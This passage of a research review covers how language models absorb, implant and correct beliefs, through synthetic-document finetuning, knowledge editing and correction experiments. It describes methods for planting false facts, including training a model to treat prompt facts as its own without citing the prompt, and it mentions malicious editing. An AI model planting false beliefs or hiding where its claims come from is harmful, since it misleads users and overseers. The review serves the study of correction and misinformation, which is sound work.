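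How credible the documents looked made little difference. Belief stayed about the same whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Even a notice at the top saying that the document was false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Models did learn to discount an unreliable source in other experiments, but there the rest of the training text showed which source was usually right. Here, every synthetic document supported the same claim. A respected name on a correction may therefore have little effect unless the model has had a chance to learn that the name goes with reliable text.

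The best predictor of success was the probability the unedited model assigned to the false fact when given a choice between it and the true one. Across the 24 facts, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. Asking the model to rate the fact's plausibility in words predicted much less. A developer could use the same test to measure the probability a model assigns to the truth about each myth before deciding how many corrections to write.

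As a side effect of this training, models trained only on synthetic documents brought up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. One trained on a false story about the approval of an ALS drug mentioned the drug when a user wanted help with a novel. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of this bias in the models' internal states. Even on the first few words of unrelated web pages, the difference between those states before and after finetuning revealed the training topic. Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the bias, although it sometimes weakened learning of the new material. Corrections scattered through a pretraining corpus would come with plenty of unrelated text, so this is mainly a problem for a developer who adds them at the end of training.

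### Beliefs set by a prompt after training

Synthetic document finetuning needs a separate run for every fact or set of facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a way around this. The researchers finetuned a model on documents that each followed a tag stating a false fact. They then put a new fact that was not in the training data in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

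Before training, Qwen3-8B acted on a fact in its prompt without attributing it to the prompt on 9% of simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On inferences and estimates, the model came close to one finetuned on the fact itself, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It was weaker when a user objected or when a question assumed the true version.

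Part of the increase came from the strict definition. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that acted on a new fact in any way rose from 30% to 57%, while the share that did so without citing the prompt rose from 8% to 32%. Much of what the model learned was to stop citing the prompt. Extra training that directly rewarded this raised the score further, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned only not to mention the tag.

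A measurement of the models' internal states gave some reassurance. When the models processed a false statement in the tag, words such as "false" and "incorrect" were prominent in the original model's internal states but not in the trained model's. However, nearly all the facts came from one generator, and the models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters.

The method could in principle also supply true facts. A developer could list corrections in the prompt of a model trained to absorb them, and the list would be easier to update than a corpus. However, it would not correct myths missing from the list, and anyone able to edit the prompt could insert a new myth. In one comparison, models finetuned separately on each fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary Ondari River, while the prompt-trained model kept most of it.

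### Ripple effects

Changing one fact should change others, which editors call ripple effects. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, describe a model that still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. An editor replaces that answer with Jakub Pachocki. The model's answer to where OpenAI's chief scientist was born should then change from Russia to Poland, although the edit never mentioned a birthplace. This question takes two steps, or hops, because the model has to retrieve the new name and then combine it with the birthplace it had already stored for Pachocki. The answer to who runs OpenAI should stay the same.

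Two sets of tests from 2023 made this problem prominent. MQuAKE consists of questions that can only be answered by reasoning from an edited fact through a chain of other facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a version with 3,000 cases, each with a chain of two to four steps. RippleEdits covers more kinds of consequence. For the OpenAI edit, its checks would include whether the model can now state what post Pachocki holds, whether it gives the new answer when the question uses another name for the company, and whether its answers about unrelated OpenAI facts stay the same.

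Early methods did badly on such questions. ROME, a 2022 forerunner of AlphaEdit, could change the answer to a single question but did poorly on questions that chain facts together, according to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026). The paper traces part of the failure to which layer holds the edit. To answer in two steps, the model has to retrieve the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If the edit puts the new name in a late layer, the model has already passed the layer where it would have looked up that person's birthplace. Writing the same edit into several layers helped considerably, but it made the model's text less natural and disturbed other facts.

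The gap persists in newer work. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that edits had high success on the edited facts but much lower accuracy on multi-hop questions, with the largest gaps in the smallest models. Progress has come partly from editing related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) introduced a method of this kind that beat the strongest competitor by 9.4% in relative terms on 200 MQuAKE cases, and by 15.8% on four-hop chains. But the editor had to supply the other facts in each chain that needed changing. Correcting a popular myth this way would require listing in advance the beliefs that depend on it.

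RippleEdits also has a set of cases about popular subjects, which *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as a challenging setting. Most misconceptions are about popular subjects too.

### The old answer under the new one

Mechanistic edits may fail to spread because they cover up the old fact without removing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this on ROME and its successor MEMIT. They found that switching off a single set of weights, containing between 4.5% and 15.3% of those in the edited layer, could undo many different edits. On edits not used to find the set, switching it off made the model prefer its original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases.

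The set of weights was the same for every fact, so it couldn't have contained the original answers, which must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues found that the edits work by producing an unusually strong signal, which later layers attend to at the expense of the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and ROME gave the new ones 0.87. When the researchers blocked the shared weights before editing, success fell from 98% to 38%.

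Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found the same shallowness with much simpler questions. They made thousands of edits, such as changing the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They worded some edits as assertions and others as denials, and tested each kind with both forms of the question. These are the results for AlphaEdit in Llama 3 8B on one of four datasets.

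| Statement used for the edit | Question | Answers giving "English" or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Her native language is English | Her native language is … | 95.6% |
| Her native language is English | Her native language is not … | 73.1% |
| Her native language is not English | Her native language is not … | 96.0% |
| Her native language is not English | Her native language is … | 83.0% |

In the last row, an edit made with a denial taught the model the claim being denied, which is the worst outcome for a debunk. The method's design probably explains much of this. AlphaEdit changes the state at the end of "Danielle Darrieux", before the model reaches "is" or "is not", so the edit can't depend on which one follows. Ordinary training adjusts weights using every token in the sentence and doesn't necessarily have this flaw. The results also varied a good deal. On another dataset, the second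 row's figure was only 4.2%, so Liu and colleagues' claim that the methods collapse everywhere is too strong.

In their other test, they asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 86.0% of direct questions but judged only 31.2% of the same facts correctly in the true-or-false format. It had learned to say "English" without treating the statement as true. A benchmark with questions only about people's names and native languages would count these edits as successes.

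### Editing errors that models really make

Huang and colleagues come closest to correction, because they edited mistakes that the models had actually made. They noticed that the usual tests don't check whether the model is wrong before editing, and that Llama 2 7B already answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three popular test sets correctly. So they asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept about 2,000 wrong answers from each.

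Success rates fell sharply on these real errors. One form of finetuning had scored 100% or just under on the older tests with Llama 2, but corrected only about 60% of the real errors in two of the three models. The two best methods left the original weights unchanged. One put the correct fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, stored corrections in a separate lookup table. GRACE did best when the question was worded exactly as in the edit, but made the models worse at answering the same question in other forms. Correct facts in the prompt carried over better, though the models easily abandoned them when a user objected.

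On questions that required several reasoning steps, most of the edited models did worse than the unedited ones. Only putting the corrected fact in the prompt improved results, and the gain was marginal. The unedited models answered some of these questions correctly despite getting the first step wrong, presumably because they had memorized the final answers. A correct final answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the corrected fact.

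This result is sobering because the edits were true and should have fitted with the rest of what the models had learned. But most of the errors were probably guesses or outdated names rather than popular myths, since the questions came from a database and covered subjects such as companies and minor public figures. The study also didn't test synthetic documents, the method that worked best for Slocum and colleagues.

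### Why correcting a myth might be easier, or harder

An implanted falsehood conflicts with the model's other knowledge. If a developer trains a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, that belief contradicts what the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites, and the model can find the mistake when asked to look. When the developer is correcting a misconception, the same conflict would help. Much of the corpus is already consistent with Canberra being Australia's capital, so a model that examined its belief in Sydney would find plenty of reasons to drop it. The developer would need to teach few of the correction's implications, because the corpus already contains many of them.

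The model should also assign a higher probability to the truth about a myth than to an egregious falsehood, because its training data usually includes corrections and accurate pages. If prior probability predicts success as well for truths as it did for falsehoods, many corrections should take fewer documents than implanting the inverse cube law did. The Kansas result is also encouraging, because 40,000 documents were enough to make the model defend the opposite of an outcome that had been national news.

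But a widespread myth, unlike the Kansas result, has appeared for decades in many genres, including parents' warnings, jokes, advice columns and stories, and most of these texts take it for granted. Slocum and colleagues had to generate such texts artificially, and their variety made the false facts affect tasks and estimates. Pretraining may have embedded popular myths in the same way, more deeply than the number of documents suggests. Corrections tend to come in one genre, the fact-check, which resembles the paraphrases that changed direct answers and little else.

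Other knowledge also supports some corrections more than others, and it offers little support for correcting a myth as isolated as the one about knuckle-cracking. Some myths have supporting knowledge of their own. Magnet therapy for arthritis, for example, comes with product descriptions, testimonials and an account of how magnets supposedly affect the blood. A correction has to displace all of that, or the model is left with both a denial and reasons to doubt it.

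The number of documents needn't be an obstacle. Writing 10,000 for each of 100 myths would cost about $2,000 at the price Slocum and colleagues paid, and the resulting 500 million tokens would be 0.05% of a trillion-token corpus. It is uncertain whether the documents would work when they make up so little of the corpus and other pages repeat the myths. In the experiments, synthetic documents made up half of the training text, and all of them concerned a single fact.

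A direct test would take myths that a model endorses, train the model on varied documents that presuppose the correct facts, and then challenge those facts in the same ways as the false ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts, but used them only to train the stricter probe. Churina and colleagues, who made models abandon true answers, name reversing such changes as their next step.

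## Whether a corrected answer changes the inferences built on it

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested the fourth premise, that correcting an answer also changes later reasoning that depends on it. They taught models false capitals, corrected those errors, and checked whether the models' answers led to the right pick in a guessing game.

### A guessing game about capitals

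Each round of the game Guess the Capital uses one country and eight city cards: the true capital, the false capital from the training text, and six capitals of other countries. The model is never shown the full set of cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed program picks a card from those answers alone.

Every city has its own pattern of right answers. The table shows possible patterns for three of the eight cards when the country is France and the false capital is Berlin. The last row shows a confused model's answers.

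| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the capital is Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| If the capital is Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| If the capital is Madrid | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| The model's answers | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The program picks the city whose pattern differs from the fewest answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer never changes the pick. Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate Paris from Berlin, and the confused model's answers matched Paris on two of them and Berlin on the other two. It also got question 3 wrong. Its answers therefore differ from the Paris and Berlin patterns in three places each, but from the Madrid pattern in only one, so the program picks Madrid, which shows that a half-learned falsehood can cause an error that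 seems unrelated to it.

Some models favor "true" or "false" whatever the question. To cancel this out, Tian and Rizoiu put each question to the model twice, once about the four named cities and once about the other four, and computed

lean = ln p("true" | question) − ln p("false" | question)

The answer counts as yes if the lean is at least as high for the named cities as for the others.

### Naming Berlin but picking Paris

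In the main experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements per target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control versions on true statements in the same positions. The training text never mentioned the game. For the direct probe, they compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after five sentence openings.

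| Model | False capital preferred on direct probes, after false training | False capital picked in the game: control → false training | True capital picked in the game: control → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
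| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The models gave the false capitals in almost all direct answers, but the falsehoods had much less effect on the game. In the smallest model, the effect weakened as the test became less like the training sentences. The model preferred the false capital every time when choosing between two cities, and 94.5% of the time when choosing among eight. On a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the true capital from the false one, its answer matched the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with about 28% for models trained on true statements.

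The training text consisted of five sentence templates, so the models may have learned which city to write after "The capital of France is" without learning much they could use elsewhere. Zhang, Li and Wu found the same weakness in models trained on plain statements of invented facts.

Some falsehoods affected the game even though the model passed the direct probe. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

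This could happen because false training can shrink the true answer's lead in probability without reversing it. In the smaller model, the true capitals that passed the probe were ahead by a factor of about 98 million per token after truthful training, but by only 1.16 after false training. A test that records only the most probable answer would have missed this change. A correction could also pass such a test when the truth is barely more probable than the myth.

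A falsehood also has more influence when a model writes out its reasoning. Asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, one falsely trained model gave the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 questions to three such models, naming the capital first produced the false city's currency or continent 63 times, and answering directly produced it once. Only four prompts passed all of Tian and Rizoiu's checks on what the models otherwise knew, so the experiment does not show how common this is. The models may also have linked Chile to the peso directly, without identifying its capital. Still, a corrected answer seems most likely to affect later reasoning when the model states the fact before drawing the inference.

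### Two attempts at repair

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the models trained on false claims in two ways. The first was replay, or further training on background text that didn't mention the target countries. A developer who deletes a myth from all future training data, and adds nothing in its place, is also relying on further training without the myth to repair the model.

Replay did not reduce the false answers. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 of 165. The background text consisted of 120 statements about geography, so some of the increase may have come from practice at producing such answers. But Llama 3.1 8B still asserted 11 of 12 false capitals after training on fresh background text, and Gemma 2 9B asserted all 12. Chang and colleagues found that models forget facts between repetitions, but here nothing in the new text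 competed with the false answer.

The second repair, training on true statements about the same countries, fixed the direct answers. Llama and Gemma each described all 12 capitals correctly afterwards. Neither returned to a false capital on 48 factual probes, even after training on another 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the target countries.

The most important test for the game used Qwen2.5-1.5B and three sets of 11 countries. The false training data replaced every true statement about a target country's capital and rotated the capitals among the countries, so France might get Berlin, Germany Madrid and Spain Paris. The models then trained on the true statements for 2,048 updates, about 2.1 million tokens. Control models with no false training went through the same correction.

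| | False training, then correction | Truthful training, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons favoring the true capital | 96.4–100% | at least 90% |
| True capital picked in the game | 10.8% | 88.4% |

Picking a card at random would give 12.5%. Before the correction, the falsely trained models scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game. Their scores fell sharply as their direct answers became correct.

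To check that the extra training alone had not caused this, Tian and Rizoiu compared correction with replay:

effect of the false history = (accuracy after correction − accuracy after replay, with false training) − (the same difference, without it)

The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. Correction harmed models that had first learned the falsehoods much more, although how much more varied widely.

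### What the corrected models had lost

The corrected models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They would have picked it often if they had still treated it as correct. About 736 of their picks were wrong, and choosing at random among the seven wrong cards for those picks would have landed on the false capital about 105 times.

The yes-or-no answers are also evidence against a hidden belief. In the example board, questions 3, 4 and 7 have the same right answer whether the capital is Paris or Berlin, so a model that treated Berlin as the capital would get them right. The corrected models got only 39.1% of such questions right, compared with 86.1% for the corrected controls. They answered "true" on 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and on 49.0% of the others, which is no better than chance. They had lost the ability to answer this kind of question about the target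 countries, whichever capital they favored.

The fourth premise failed in this experiment, since the right answer did not lead to the right decision. The premise describes a model that still relies on the myth, but the failure here was different, and Tian and Rizoiu do not identify its cause. A developer would also need a different remedy, because more corrections would help against a leftover myth but might worsen damage that correction had caused.

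The result also rests on only one small model, one kind of fact and three runs. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test three models on three kinds of fact, but six of the nine combinations failed a competence check before any false training began. In two of the remaining three, some of the corrected controls also did badly in the game.

Training that removes every true statement about a fact is also unlike a real corpus, where the myth and the truth appear together. Another experiment with the same model was more realistic, adding 1,000 false statements per country alongside 465 true ones. Correction then brought accuracy on direct questions to 98.8%, while game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The falsehoods may have had little to do with this loss, because several controls also did poorly after further training, and models previously trained on falsehoods sometimes did better and sometimes worse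 than models that weren't.

There were faint signs that the false capitals still had some influence. They accounted for 31 of the 143 wrong picks, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The true capital's lead over the false one was also much smaller than in the corrected controls. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the controls on 72. In one corrected model, stating the true capital in the prompt raised the score from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. That model could evidently still play the game but did not always use the corrected fact.

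Concentrated training at the end of a model's development can damage the model even when all the training text is true. After training on true capitals and a small set of background documents, Llama 3.1 8B responded to all 768 prompts in another decision task by repeating a passage of background text. Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.39 points on the academic test MMLU after training on a false capital, only 0.31 points more than a model trained on the true one.

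None of these experiments began with a popular misconception. The models had learned the true capitals before the researchers taught them false ones, so the correction restored old knowledge. A model that has favored a myth since pretraining may have much less true knowledge for a correction to restore.

### The story of the arsonists

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and that 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires.

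One group of models trained on the misleading posts, a second on corrected versions, and a third on neutral background text. The corrected posts replaced the false ones, so no model learned the false story and then its correction. The study therefore compares what models learn from false and true text, but does not test whether a correction can undo what a model has already learned. The models were small Qwen models, and the 100 misleading passages made up under 2% of the training tokens.

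Each group had three models, and each model answered 12 requests for things such as summaries, opinions and public briefings.

| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson | Answers giving a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 assertions of the false story were answers to requests that did not mention arson. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and some of the others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed the other eight. The corrected posts largely kept the story of the arrests out of the models' answers, but the models trained on them still got the number of charges wrong as often as the first group.

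In a follow-up experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Each row of the table summarizes 12 answers.

| Number in the training text | Wording in the training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
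| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the story from the wording, and the number had little effect. A fact-check that changed 183 to 24 but kept the phrase "arrested for arson" would leave the main error in place. Even models trained on the right number and the right wording gave a complete and accurate account in only one of 12 answers.

The researchers also asked for the number of people charged and applied a fixed rule to each reply, checking whether the number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true number, 24, is below both. During training on the misleading posts, replies giving 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, but the rule's wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 became 133, which is also above both thresholds.

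Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models lost the exact number but kept the sense that it was large. The neutral models weaken this explanation, because they had never seen the posts but also often answered 133, and they made 68 wrong decisions. The models trained on corrected posts did best, but they still made 48 wrong decisions out of 96, and no model in any group gave 24 at the end.

### How far the comparison with people holds

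Tian and Rizoiu compare their results with research on people, including the warehouse-fire experiments. In both people and models, testing only whether they state the fact correctly can miss errors in inferences that depend on it.

The warehouse students' mistakes followed the retracted claim, whereas the corrected capital models made varied mistakes and favored the false capital less than chance would predict. Another difference is that the students could still answer questions about the fire.

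Before correction, the falsely trained models showed the opposite pattern to the students in Johnson and Seifert's study. The students seldom named the paint and gas when asked directly but often used them in other answers. The models nearly always preferred the false capital on direct probes but rarely picked it in the game.

The bushfire study can't show continued influence, because the models it trained on corrected posts never saw the false ones. They are more like the warehouse students who read from the start that the closet was empty.

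The human effect also depends on the material and on how the correction is written. *Did he or didn't he?* found only mixed evidence for it in three experiments on how people judge a man named John. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, retracted claims influenced readers' inferences less when the correction explicitly reminded them of the original claim. Tian and Rizoiu corrected the capitals with plain true statements, so their experiments don't show whether a debunk would have carried over to the game any better.

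Corrections without explanations seem to be weak for both people and models, but the evidence for models comes from prompts. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers, without any reasons. Compared with a mixed group of peers, a unanimously wrong group raised the rate at which initially correct models switched to a wrong answer by 47.3 percentage points, while a unanimously right group raised the rate at which initially wrong models switched to the right answer by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues point to the lack of explanations, which also weakens corrections for people. But they note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which could account for much of the gap.

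### Knowing a correction without applying it

Other recent experiments tested models that already had the right answer. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks. For example, a user might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, or request a leaflet warning piano students that it does. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the claims it had corrected alone went uncorrected inside a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims alone and 10.0% in tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%.

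The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so some of these models were following the prompt. The frontier models in the test also have much stronger successors now. But more corrective text in pretraining is unlikely to fix this kind of failure, because the models had already learned that the claims were false. Chen and colleagues found that one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the false words about as low a probability inside a task as outside it. When they added a signal associated with correcting to the model's internal state, its correction rate on a test of such tasks rose from zero to 58.2%.

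A model can also pass on a myth without endorsing it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write news articles from a mixture of true and false accounts, then gave some of them earlier articles as source material. In the final round, the articles in this group endorsed the false claims 8.33 percentage points less often than those written only from outside sources, but repeated them in full 7.29 points more often. If such articles enter a later training corpus, they add mentions of the myth without clearly rejecting it.

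A model can know the relevant facts and still choose the wrong action, even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested fast models that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning, along with one reasoning model, GPT-6.1. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question about the situation correctly 73% to 85% of the time. When the researchers changed a policy, the systems read the change correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases.

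Those factual questions did not always cover everything a decision required, so some of these errors may reflect missing facts. Li and colleagues therefore built situations in which the facts fully determined the right action. An ordinary computer program that combined a model's own factual answers chose the right action between 96% and 100% of the time, so the models had the facts but did not combine them reliably.

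In mathematics, a false statement from the user can override what a model knows. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave models problems they could already solve and added a wrong equation. Accuracy fell by 10% to 72%, even when the models were instructed to correct such errors. Finetuning GPT-4o-mini to make the correction in its first reasoning step raised its accuracy from 85.6% to 95.7%, almost its score without the wrong equation. An early correction gives later steps a true statement to build on, whereas the answer to the currency question was built on a false statement about the capital.

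A correct fact can help a model's reasoning much more when it is in the prompt than when it is in the training data. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified facts that each model lacked and supplied them for multi-step questions. On questions based on Wikidata, Qwen-3 8B reached the right answer through sound reasoning 10.3% of the time without help and 77.7% with the missing facts in its prompt. After finetuning on the facts, it scored 10.4%. The finetuning may have failed to teach the facts, or the model may have learned them without using them. Putting the facts in the prompt barely helped the Llama models, however, and made little difference on most coding and mathematics problems.

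Training text that uses a fact works better than text that only states it. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) wrote a short story explaining each new fact. They had the model generate questions that required combining the fact with something it had already learned. A copy of the model that was given the story answered these questions, and the model in training learned to give the same answers, usually without the story.

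They compared this with finetuning on direct questions about each fact. Some new facts were realistic, such as a new chief executive, and others were implausible, such as Swedish being Japan's official language. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned before answering.

| Training | Realistic facts: stated correctly | Realistic facts: used in multi-step questions | Implausible facts: stated correctly | Implausible facts: used in multi-step questions |
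|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on direct questions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 99.3% | 27.1% |
| Multi-step questions, final answers only | 98.2% | 94.4% | 72.3% | 43.6% |
| Multi-step questions, with written reasoning | 100% | 89.8% | 97.9% | 83.0% |

After ordinary finetuning, the model could state nearly all of the implausible facts but used them in only about a quarter of the questions that depended on them. In one case, a model trained on final answers recalled an implausible fact, called it "fictional" while reasoning and returned to the old answer. Realistic facts carried over to dependent questions far better under every method that trained on final answers. A correction of a popular myth should behave more like a realistic fact, since it is true and fits with most of what the model has learned.

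Gao and colleagues did not test popular myths, and they finetuned a model that was already trained. But their method suggests what corrective text could contain besides statements of the fact and denials of the myth. For Canberra, it could include a question about which lake lies at the center of Australia's capital, since a model can't answer that correctly if it believes the capital is Sydney. For the knuckle myth, it could include a pianist's request for a routine to protect her joints, answered with advice that doesn't tell her to stop cracking her knuckles.
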